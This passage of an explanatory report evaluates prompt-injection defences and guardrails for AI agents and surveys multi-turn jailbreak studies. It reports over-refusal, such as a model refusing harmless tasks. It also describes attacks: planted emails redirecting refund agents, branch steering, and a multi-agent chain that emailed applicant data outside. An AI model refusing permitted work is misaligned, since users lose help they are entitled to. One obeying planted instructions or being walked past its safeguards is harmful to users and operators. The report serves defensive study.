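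### How many tasks it can still complete

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. They divided each task's tools among several agents and ran CaMeL on each agent. They measured completion rates on 97 tasks without attacks, and attack success rates on 949 combinations of a task and an attack.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL |
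|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack on GPT-4.1 but halved the number of tasks the model completed. GPT-5.5's task completion fell by only 13 percentage points, but none of the attacks had worked on it without CaMeL, so this test showed no benefit from the defense. The researchers caution that stronger attacks might well succeed against GPT-5.5. CaMeL's guarantee is most useful against attacks that haven't been tested yet.

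Fable 5's figures are low partly because it often refused harmless tasks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with it. Better models generally lost less with CaMeL, but on a separate test about industrial equipment, GPT-5.5 fell from 87.5% to 82.1% and Fable 5 from 88.4% to 67.0%.

These runs used no data policies, so their results don't reflect the honest requests that a policy would deny. The results also depend a good deal on the set-up. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a competing defence, tested an adapted version of CaMeL on ordinary AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, while the competing defence completed 59.

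Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues saw happened because CaMeL plans before it reads. If the hotel's email says that the customer should claim from her airline instead, an ordinary assistant can look up the flight, but CaMeL can do so only if its program already included that possibility.

The problem grows when an agent works by looking at a screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write programs with many fallback routes. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. Larger commercial models kept at most 57% of their usual performance.

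*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and the agent had to get it from what it read. "Do what the hotel's email asks" is such a request. A planner that can't read the email has almost nothing to plan with, so CaMeL would be least useful on the tasks that most need protection. The travel company can avoid some of this problem by having the assistant ask the customer what she wants before it opens anything.

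### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL assumes that the user is honest. That suits an employee working through the support inbox, but anyone can open the travel company's chat window. A hostile customer's message would count as the trusted request and could shape the plan directly, so the server still has to check whose booking it is and how much the customer paid.

Planted text can also affect which of the plan's existing branches the program follows. Suppose the program issues a refund if the email confirms a cancellation and otherwise contacts the hotel. A false confirmation then triggers a refund without adding any new action. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. In their tests, an advert disguised as a cookie notice could lead an agent to an attacker's website through a click that the agent's plan allowed. For refunds, the company can check the cancellation in its own records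 instead of relying on the email.

Branches can also hide where a value came from. Suppose a program sets the refund limit to €500 if the email describes the customer as a VIP. The privileged model wrote the number 500, so a simple labelling system treats it as trusted, even though the email determined whether it applied. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that labels that follow data but ignore branches aren't enough for every plan. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to close this gap, but Peters-Gill and colleagues note that its interpreter can miss some such dependencies, particularly when they involve a branch the program didn't take.

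Dividing work among several agents creates another gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. They planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents safely treated it as data, but the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

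The fix sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. This stopped all the remaining attacks in the test, though GPT-5.5's completion rate fell further, from 73.2% to 66.0%. If the travel company's email assistant passes work to a refund assistant, it needs the same separation.

CaMeL checks policies one tool call at a time, as the program runs. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to express rules about a whole task, such as "every open complaint must eventually be resolved". Their extension checks the complete program before it starts. If the program could break a rule, the planner gets an example of the violation and tries again. Checking in advance also keeps a task from failing at the last step because, for example, a refund needed an approval that nobody had requested.

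### Looking for attacks as well

Meta's LlamaFirewall instead looks for signs of an attack. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes three main parts. Prompt Guard 2, the small classifier from the earlier comparison of guard models, examines input. Alignment Checks, which the researchers call experimental, examines the agent's reasoning for signs that it has been hijacked or is pursuing the wrong goal. CodeShield looks for security flaws in code the agent writes.

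In the planted refund example, Prompt Guard might flag the hotel's email. If it didn't, Alignment Checks might detect that the agent had switched from refunding a hotel stay to sending itineraries to a stranger. CodeShield would help only if the assistant wrote code. If all three missed the attack, LlamaFirewall would do nothing to limit the damage.

Developers can add LlamaFirewall to an existing assistant without deciding in advance every plan it might follow. The assistant can still change course after reading an email, and the only drawbacks for customers are false alarms and delays. Meta uses LlamaFirewall in its own products and recommends it alongside the Rule of Two.

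Willison argues that catching 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. This is a strong objection to relying on a detector alone, but it matters much less when the worst a missed attack can do is refund €120 to the card used for the payment. OpenAI similarly advises companies never to use a model's judgement as the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. The travel company should therefore put the limits in its refund tool first and add detectors afterwards.

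## How is the accuracy of a guardrail measured?

Even with firm limits on its refund tool, the travel company needs to choose a detector. Developers often advertise their detectors with a single score from a public test set. A high score doesn't guarantee that a detector will be usable, because about half the messages in a typical test set are harmful, while hardly any of the company's real messages are.

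### Catches, misses and false alarms

A guard model can flag a harmful message or miss it, and it can pass a harmless message or flag it by mistake. Counting these outcomes gives three rates:

recall = harmful messages flagged / all harmful messages

false positive rate = harmless messages flagged / all harmless messages

precision = harmful messages flagged / all messages flagged

F1 combines two of them:

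F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A guard model that flags everything has a recall of 100%. On a test set that is half harmful, its precision is 50% and its F1 is 67 out of 100, which is surprisingly high for a model that is useless because it cannot tell harmful examples from harmless ones.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can hide which kind of error a model tends to make. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven public test sets. Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 54% and OLMo-2-7B 68%. Llama mostly flagged harmless items, while OLMo mostly missed harmful ones. Llama flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, whereas OLMo flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones.

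Changing a guard model's threshold to reduce false negatives increases false positives, and vice versa, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

### One million messages, 100 of them harmful

Suppose the travel assistant receives a million messages, of which 100 are harmful. A guard model with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 95 of the 100. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900:

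precision = 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

On the company's traffic, fewer than 1% of the guard model's flags are correct, and its F1 is below 2. On a test set where half the examples are harmful, the same model would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 97.

A false positive rate of 0.05% produces about 500 false alarms, and 16% of the flags are correct. A small team could read all 595 flagged messages. Raising recall to 100% without lowering the false positive rate would catch five more harmful messages and leave precision at about 1%. Anthropic's final classifier system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic, so rates this low are possible.

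Measuring such a low rate takes many harmless messages. *BACGUARD* (2026) describes a guardrail that stops users of web applications from reaching data they have no right to see. The guardrail blocked none of 1,732 harmless requests, but its true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.22%, the top of the 95% confidence range. By a common rule of thumb, zero false alarms in n messages rules out rates above roughly 3/n. To show that its rate is below 0.05%, the travel company would need about 6,000 harmless messages without a false alarm.

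### Recall at a low false positive rate

A more useful test sets the false positive rate first, at 1% for example, and then measures recall. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, did this alongside the usual F1 scores. ExpGuard is their own guard model for finance, medicine and law, and WildGuard comes from the research institute Allen AI. These are the results for prompts from AEGIS 2.0:

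| Guard model | F1 | Recall | False positive rate | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 83.7 | 87.0% | 24.5% | 36.9% |
| WildGuard | 80.8 | 91.8% | 41.2% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 76.4 | 65.1% | 6.5% | 44.1% |

Llama Guard 3 has the lowest F1 of the three but the highest recall at a 1% false positive rate. WildGuard has a respectable F1, but it would be nearly useless to a company that can't interrupt more than 1% of harmless messages.

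Reasoning before a verdict can make a guardrail miss more harmful items when its false positive rate is kept low. In *Reasoning's Razor*, a study from Apple, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to reason before giving a safety verdict. At the default threshold, the model caught 76.9% of harmful items, with a false positive rate of 15.3%. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 13.8%, compared with 40.0% without the reasoning step.

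The researchers traced this to overconfidence. In one case, the model first gave a safe message a 9% chance of being unsafe, then raised that to 99% as it reasoned. When wrong verdicts have scores as extreme as right ones, no threshold can separate them. Combining the scores from both modes recovered much of the benefit of each.

Recall at a 1% false positive rate is sensitive to labeling errors. If a test set has 300 harmless items, 1% is three items, so a few wrong labels can greatly change the result.

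Developers still mostly report F1. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which introduces a guard model called LLaDA-Guard, uses F1 at a threshold of 0.5 and notes that the real share of harmful messages is often unknown. That's a fair reason for a developer with many different customers to use F1, but the travel company can estimate the share of harmful messages it receives.

### Who decides what is harmful?

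Researchers build test sets by writing prompts, borrowing them from older collections or generating them with a language model. Waibl and colleagues used all three methods to compare 33 systems, and two of the researchers approved every prompt in the input test. They generated some of the harmful prompts with a version of a Mistral model. In the first run, another small Mistral model scored well above the other systems, catching 97%. After the researchers had other models paraphrase the generated prompts, its score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely changed. The small model had probably been responding to the writing style of the Mistral model that generated the prompts.

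Each item then needs a label. For ExpGuard's test set, three language models from different developers each chose a harm category, and Choi and colleagues kept only the items on which at least two agreed. People with banking experience then checked the financial items. Their agreement with the models on prompts was 0.89 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is very high, but the checkers were revising labels the models had already assigned, and no doctors or lawyers checked the other items.

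Even careful labelling depends on a policy about what counts as harmful. One prompt in the ExpGuard data is a request for instructions on arbitrage betting, which means betting on every outcome with different bookmakers to guarantee a profit. The prompt is labelled "harmful", with an explanation that many betting platforms forbid the practice, though it isn't always illegal. A bookmaker's chatbot should probably refuse this request, but a maths-tutoring chatbot could reasonably answer it.

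Hu's seven test sets differ more widely in what their labels measure. One labels whether a prompt is harmful, another whether an action is immoral, and a third whether a statement about a group is toxic. Several dedicated guard models missed more items outside the harms their developers had designed them to detect. Hu also excluded statements with middling toxicity scores, and Waibl and colleagues left out borderline prompts. Such exclusions make the labels more reliable, but they also make the test easier than classifying real traffic.

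The false positive rate can also change with how the test messages are labelled, even if the guardrail's decisions stay the same. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that Uber uses to keep each of its assistants to its intended job. Some of the test messages combined a legitimate request with a forbidden one, such as a booking plus an instruction to send data to a stranger. The guardrail blocked 92.2% of these. Its false positive rate over the whole test is 3.6% if such messages should be blocked, but 17.1% if they should be allowed. The travel company should therefore decide how to treat them before it compares products.

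### New subjects, languages and prompts

OpenAI's moderation tool had an F1 of 79.0 on OpenAI's own test set and 0.5 on ExpGuard's prompts about finance, medicine and law. The tool was built to detect categories such as hate and violence, which don't cover most of these prompts. Specialist language also makes harmful requests harder to recognize. A guard model can miss the harm in a request for ways to obscure a "haircut" if it hasn't learned that in finance a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value. ExpGuard scored 93.3 on the same prompts, but it had the advantage of training data produced by the same process as the test.

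A guardrail's accuracy also depends on the language of the text it checks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail from the security vendor Sangfor that retrains itself on attacks it missed in customers' traffic. From April to June 2026, it learned to catch 14 of 15 new kinds of attack. The other one used a language with little training data, and staff took over after two failed attempts. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual test of 11 guard models, highlights a low false positive rate only when the model also catches at least half of the harmful items. This is sensible, since a model that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero.

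Conversation length can matter as much, as Pramod and colleagues found with requests split across messages. Most public comparisons use single messages, so their scores may not apply to long conversations.

A guard model's training data may also include the test prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts put a harmful request in a business or research setting. The accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suspects that the public prompts overlap with the model's training data but can't prove it.

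However, the two groups of prompts aren't directly comparable. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, and most of the guard models did better on harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3's accuracy appears to fall from 51.1% to 24.8%, but it caught only 21.8% of harmful prompts overall, so most of the fall comes from the different mix. Qwen3Guard caught 82.0% of harmful prompts overall, so the mix can't explain its drop, which looks real, at least for the kinds of attack that Young chose to write.

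*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop for a detector called protectai-v2, from a perfect F1 on a test set that overlapped with public data to an F1 of zero on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, another public collection. The paper attributes this to memorisation. But JailbreakBench contains many plain harmful requests, and a detector built to spot injections may let those through, as Meta's Prompt Guard 2 did. Either way, the travel company should test any guard model on its own unpublished messages.

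### A vendor compares three cloud platforms

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the built-in guardrails of three large cloud platforms. Unit 42 ran the same language model on each platform, with every filter at its strictest setting. It is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in finding gaps.

| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked on input, out of 1,000 | Jailbreaks blocked on input, out of 123 |
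|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 65 |
| 2 | 6 | 112 |
| 3 | 131 | 114 |

Platform 3 blocked two more jailbreaks than Platform 2, but also 125 more harmless prompts. Maths questions made up 95 of its 131 false alarms. Platform 3 might have matched Platform 2 with a less strict setting, but Unit 42 tested only one setting.

With the input filters off, the model itself refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks. The output filters raised the number stopped to between 117 and 122. A company that credits its guardrail with every refusal will therefore overestimate how many jailbreaks the guardrail stops.

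Unit 42 finished testing before March 10, 2025, so the products have probably changed since then. Its article doesn't name the platforms, which makes the results hard to check or to use when buying. Some of the counts are also inconsistent. If Platform 1 blocked 65 jailbreaks, it missed 58, but the article's breakdown of the misses adds up to 51.

### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

*Over-refusal* happens when a system declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Measuring it takes harmless prompts that look suspicious, because ordinary ones, such as questions about capital cities, are an easy test. XSTest, the set with the question about killing a computer process, introduced matched pairs for this purpose. *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that XSTest sets safe prompts with alarming words against unsafe ones. A system that reacts only to the word "kill" will get one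 prompt wrong in each pair that uses it.

OR-Bench made this kind of test much larger by rewriting harmful prompts into harmless ones. According to *Trust The Typical* (2026), it has a main set of 80,000 prompts, a harder subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts that a model should refuse. The toxic prompts show whether a model avoids over-refusal only by answering everything. OR-Bench's grading method, which *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) also applied to XSTest, separates direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals. Both kinds of refusal count as over-refusal, so a model can't improve its score by changing the subject instead of refusing directly.

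*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that several models over-refused much more often on XSTest than on OR-Bench. Two language models acting as judges agreed almost perfectly about over-refusal (correlation 0.990) but only weakly about borderline harmful answers (0.356). Over-refusal is also high in models that take audio. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash Preview refused 55.9% of harmless audio queries designed to seem harmful.

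A guardrail that raises few false alarms on one test may raise many on another. WildGuard flagged only 1.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest, but 41.2% of those in AEGIS 2.0.

The travel company also can't use an ordinary guard model to count over-refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a refusal is safe text, so Llama Guard 3 correctly labels it safe and doesn't flag the over-refusal. The company needs a separate check for refusals, and should count the model's refusals together with the guardrail's blocks, because a customer who asks how to shoot the sunset from her hotel balcony gets no help in either case.

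### Silent trials on live traffic

A guardrail can run on real messages for a while without blocking anything, which engineers call *shadow mode*. The software records each verdict but doesn't change the reply the customer gets.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a check for fabricated output. On its first day, the check raised a false alarm about a star-rating field that about ten sources repeated legitimately. It would have raised the same alarm every day, so the developers corrected the rule. The next 26 days passed without an alarm, which is good evidence that the false alarm was gone but doesn't show whether the check would catch a real fabrication.

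Measuring a guardrail's error rate requires someone to determine which flags were right, because the share of messages flagged doesn't show this. At Uber, a stronger model judges sampled messages without seeing the guardrail's verdict. Reviewers then examine the cases where the model and the guardrail disagree, along with a sample of those where they agree, since both can make the same mistake. Pal and colleagues also keep the examples that prompted a change separate from those used to test it. Uber puts a new policy through a silent trial, then a limited rollout, and can restore the old one if something goes wrong.

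Sampling works much better for false alarms than for misses. In the million-message example, the guard model with a 1% false positive rate misses five harmful messages, which are among the nearly 990,000 that passed. A random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none of them, so the company has to measure recall with its own harmful test messages. Sending uncertain cases to people can also help. Hu found that setting aside each model's least confident verdicts lowered the error rate among the rest, though the reduction varied widely between models.

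The company should repeat the trial when anything important changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies probes that read a model's activations and keep the same threshold after the model changes. It counts a probe as damaged if an update at least doubles or at least halves its false positive rate. A halved rate may mean that the probe has also stopped flagging harmful messages.

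### Choosing between two guard models

Uber wanted 90% of its checks to finish within 0.1 seconds, which ruled out some of the more accurate models. Qwen2.5-3B had a median time of 0.081 seconds but approved only 49% to 67% of harmless messages, depending on the test set. Qwen3-VL-30B approved 96% to 99% and let through 7% of a general set of attacks, but took 0.150 seconds. Uber chose Qwen3-30B-A3B because it took 0.095 seconds and approved 99% to 100% of harmless messages, even though it let through 15% of the attacks, about twice as many as Qwen3-VL-30B.

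The best systems differ much more in speed and price than in accuracy. In Waibl and colleagues' test of harmful replies, the larger Qwen3Guard caught 95.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 caught 95.4%, and neither flagged any harmless replies. Qwen3Guard took 0.13 seconds per reply and GPT-5.2 took 1.12 seconds. At the prices in the study, checking a million replies one at a time would cost $86 with Qwen3Guard and $950 with GPT-5.2. Checking them in batches would reduce Qwen3Guard's cost to $11.

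Now suppose the travel company has tested two imaginary guard models on its own messages. Staff need two minutes to review each flag.

| Per million messages, 100 of them harmful | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.05% |
| Harmful messages missed | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 500 |
| Staff time for review | 336 hours | 19 hours |
| Delay per message | 0.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

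Guard A catches 15 more harmful messages but raises about 9,500 more false alarms, or roughly 630 for each extra catch. The review time would also cost far more than the computing. If a miss means a refund that the payment system already limits to the price of the booking, preventing it is not worth interrupting 630 customers. The company may well accept that many false alarms if a miss means overlooking someone who is suicidal, particularly if a flag brings in a trained person instead of blocking the customer.

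If Guard A returns scores, the company should first raise the guard's threshold until its false positive rate is also 0.05%. If Guard A still catches more than 80 of the 100 harmful messages, it is the better choice on both accuracy and speed.

If it doesn't, the company can put the two in a cascade, where the second model checks only the messages that Guard A flags, and block a message when both flag it. This would catch between 75 and 80 of the harmful messages, depending on how much the two models' misses overlap, and raise at most 500 false alarms. Only about 1% of customers would wait the extra 0.7 seconds.

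## Why is testing with single prompts not enough?

Most of the recall figures for guard models come from tests that show the model each harmful message once. Many chatbot tests also send each attack only once, and a judge decides whether the reply was harmful. A real attacker can keep trying after a refusal.

Suppose a hostile customer wants the travel assistant to refund her ticket when the rules don't allow it. She could send the same request fifty times and hope that one reply grants it. She could use each refusal to revise her next attempt. Or she could spend ten messages in one conversation building a story that makes the refund seem normal.

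Repeated tries, adaptation and built-up context are separate effects, and they need different defences. For example, a daily limit on messages makes it harder to try fifty times but does little against a story that works in ten messages. Many published tests mix the three effects.

### Repeated tries

Language models usually choose each token with some randomness, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. If an attack has a probability p of working on each try, and the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of k tries works is:

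1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For a 2% chance per try and 50 tries, this gives:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%

An attack that rarely succeeds in a single-prompt test will therefore probably work for someone who can keep retrying it for an afternoon. Even if a test records no successes in 100 tries, the true success rate could be as high as 3% by the 3/n rule of thumb. At that rate, an attacker would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries.

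The formula assumes that every goal has the same chance of success. Suppose 2% of the attacker's goals work every time and the other 98% never do. The average success rate is still 2% per try, but 50 tries at each goal still achieve only 2% of the goals. Testers have to repeat each attack to tell the two cases apart.

Chouldechova and colleagues did this with Meta's old Llama 2 models. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. About 20% of single tries succeeded at most settings, but at higher temperatures more goals had a small chance of success instead of almost none, so more of them succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

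Repeated tries can also make an attack method look better than it is. In one published comparison, a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of goals and an older one on 31%. But the new method could pick from 392 responses per goal, while the older one got a single response. With 392 independent tries, a 1% chance of success per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

The researchers then sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, a judge rated at least one of the 50 replies harmful. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, with a slightly different judge. Both figures are probably too high, because the requests include some that a chatbot could reasonably answer, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

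### Changing the attack after each reply

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured what an attacker gains by reading the assistant's replies. They wrote 21 scenarios in which an assistant does a job and the attacker controls part of what it reads, such as a support ticket or a supplier's email. One language model wrote the attacks and another played the assistant, for up to 15 rounds. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro played both roles in every combination, for a total of 945 contests. The attacker won if a program found a forbidden result in the assistant's output, such as a leaked password.

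| Assistant | Attacks that succeeded in round 1 | Within 5 rounds | Within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 4.1% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 3.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 7.3% | 16.8% |

These are revised figures. The abstract that Jain and colleagues presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, gave 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 rounds. In both versions, a test that stopped after one attempt would have missed nearly everything. The rates were still rising at round 15, so a longer test would probably have found more.

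The assistant started every round in a new session with no memory of the earlier ones, so built-up context can't explain the rise. Repeated tries might explain part of it. Attacks succeeded in the first round in three of the 945 contests (0.3%). At that rate, about 5% would succeed within 15 rounds, but the actual figure was 11.4%. The 5% estimate is uncertain because it is based on so few successes.

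A control experiment on three of the scenarios gives better evidence. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers without that record won none of 36, although both groups had 15 tries per contest. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the assistant approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but 11 wins against none is still a large difference.

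The adaptive attackers also learned whether the program had counted each attempt as a success. The customer in the travel company's chat window gets similar feedback because she can read the replies. An outsider who plants text in an email may get none, and would then be more like the attackers that won no contests.

One scenario closely resembles the travel company's situation. An assistant drafts replies to support tickets, and an attacker who wrote one of the tickets tries to get a referral code into a reply. This worked in 30 of 45 contests, while six other scenarios had no successes. The figure overstates the danger, because the program also counted replies to the attacker's own ticket, where the code may harm nobody. The company would still learn more from this scenario than from the average over all 21.

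Jain and colleagues also replayed 62 successful series of attacks unchanged. These worked again in 67% of trials against the same model but in only 12% against the other two. A company can therefore use old attacks to check whether a fix worked, but attacks collected on another model will miss many weaknesses in its own assistant.

### Does the conversation itself help?

It's possible that multi-turn attacks do better only because they give the attacker more tries. *AutoAdv* (2025) describes an automated attack that succeeded 86% of the time over five turns and 35% of the time with a single prompt. The paper credits the improvement to gradual steering and to learning from the replies. But five independent tries with a 35% chance each would do just as well:

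1 − 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.88, or 88%

Some goals are harder than others, so plain retries would probably fall somewhat short of 88%, but they could still account for most of the improvement.

A fair comparison of single-prompt and multi-turn attacks should give both the same number of calls to the target model. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) allows one conversation of up to five turns per goal and adjusts its single-prompt methods to make roughly as many calls. *MultiBreak* (2026) allows one attempt of each kind at the same harmful goals, and the conversations expose more failures. This is some evidence that context built up over a conversation helps attacks succeed, although a separate tool wrote the single prompts and may have written weaker attacks.

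Conversations may also be unnecessary once someone has found an attack that works. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, took 537 conversations in which people had jailbroken a model and condensed the user's messages from each into a single prompt. Across three prompt formats and four models, the condensed prompts did between 7.8 percentage points worse and 14.3 points better than a replay of the original conversation.

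The paper's main result is more favourable to single prompts, with improvements of 3.6 to 17.5 points, but it uses the best of the three formats for each conversation. This gives the condensed version three tries and the original conversation only one. The condensed prompts also sometimes got less harmful answers. On GPT-4o mini, 31.7% of the replayed conversations ended in a reply with the maximum harm score, compared with 15.6% to 22.9% for the condensed versions.

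These results show that an attacker can often deliver an existing attack in one message. But people developed these attacks by reacting to a model's replies, so the results don't show that anyone would have found them without a conversation. A replayed conversation is also at a disadvantage because its messages don't adapt to the new model's replies.

An assistant's memory can even make attacks less likely to succeed. In another experiment by Jain and colleagues, 57% of attacks succeeded when the assistant forgot each round and 31% when it remembered, presumably because it could see the earlier attempts. When the researchers gave the attacker instructions suited to a continuing conversation, 4% of attacks succeeded against the assistant without memory and 15% against the one with it. With only 54 contests in each group, this difference could be due to chance.

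Built-up context is therefore the least well established of the three effects. The travel company still has to test for it, because single-message checks miss cases like the divided refund.

### Human testers and long conversations

In 2024, experienced red-teamers attacked models through an ordinary chat window for the data company Scale AI. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues describe tests of four defences, all built into a small Llama 3 model, against 240 harmful goals. Each person had up to 30 minutes per goal, and up to three people could try the same goal. Human reviewers and a language model checked the successes.

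The researchers also ran six automated single-turn attacks on three of the defences. The red-teamers reached 52%, 75% and 88% of the goals on these defences. The automated attacks reached 8%, 10% and 68%, even when a goal counted as reached if any of the six worked. On the fourth defence, the red-teamers reached 70% of the goals, although its developers had reported that no automated attack succeeded.

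The researchers published 537 successful jailbreaks from the project. These conversations contain 2,912 prompts, an average of between five and six each. Ha and colleagues later condensed this collection.

The tests showed that a defence can do very well against automated attacks and still fail against people. They don't show how much of the difference came from the extra turns, because the people also had human judgement, up to 30 minutes and a choice of temperature settings, and could change their approach after each reply. Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing the two sets of rates. The models tested are now old and had no separate guard models around them.

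Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 newer closed models for Cisco, which sells AI security products. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and ran a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt. These are the success rates for six of the models:

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
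| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34% | 88% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models, but a company that looked only at single prompts would have chosen GPT-5.4 instead. The other two Amazon models in the test also did much worse on single prompts than on multi-turn attacks. The gap between a model's two rates shows that one is a poor guide to the other, but it doesn't measure the effect of extra turns, because the two halves of the test contain different attacks.

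In July 2026, The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reported that Cisco researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns and obtained information about biological weapons. The article gives success rates of 8% to 88% across 15 models. That range matches Conley and Chang's report from May, so the figures probably come from the same tests. If so, they cover many subjects, including hate speech and attempts to extract a system prompt, and describe models without the filters and instructions of a finished product. They would therefore not measure the chance of getting weapons advice from ChatGPT.

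*Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026 by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes covert tests that spring of four finished products: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO chose the four most used platforms and randomly assigned each to one of two scenarios for planning a serious attack. GAO then reported the results under letters instead of the platforms' names.

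All four platforms produced plans that GAO judged feasible after its own research and interviews with experts. Each took less than 12 hours. The platforms' safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. GAO notes that the information wasn't new, but that the platforms assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months.

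GAO's four tests are the most direct evidence here that persistence can defeat the complete safeguards of a major chatbot. A tester who stopped at the first refusal would have recorded a pass. However, four tests are too few to establish a success rate or a ranking, and hours of work by a determined person combine all three effects.

### Why success rates can't be compared

Suppose the travel company's testers have ten goals, such as obtaining a stranger's itinerary. They try each goal in five conversations of eight messages. Six conversations succeed, and these cover four of the goals. The testers can now report three success rates:

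- Per prompt: 6 / 400 = 1.5%
- Per conversation: 6 / 50 = 12%
- Per goal: 4 / 10 = 40%

All three rates are correct. A firm that sells guardrails would probably prefer to advertise the lowest rate, and a firm that sells security tests the highest. The rate per prompt falls as conversations get longer, because most messages only prepare for the one that succeeds. The rate per goal usually rises as testers add conversations, because they get more tries at each goal.

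Published results differ in what they count. Li and colleagues count goals, Jain and colleagues count contests of up to 15 rounds, and Conley and Chang count attacks, averaging about 4.8 per conversation. If those attacks were independent, GPT-5.4's rate of 25% per attack would mean at least one success in about 74% of conversations. The true figure could be much lower if the successes were concentrated in a few conversations. Either way, the 25% can't be compared with a rate per goal from another test.

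Even two rates per goal can differ because of the attacker's budget or the judge. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, ran five automated multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful goals. They first gave each attack its original judge and a budget of up to 50 exchanges with the target. Then they cut the budget to ten exchanges with no restarts, and separately required three different judges to agree on each success. These are the results for GPT-5:

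| Attack | Original budget and judge | Smaller budget | Three judges agree | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

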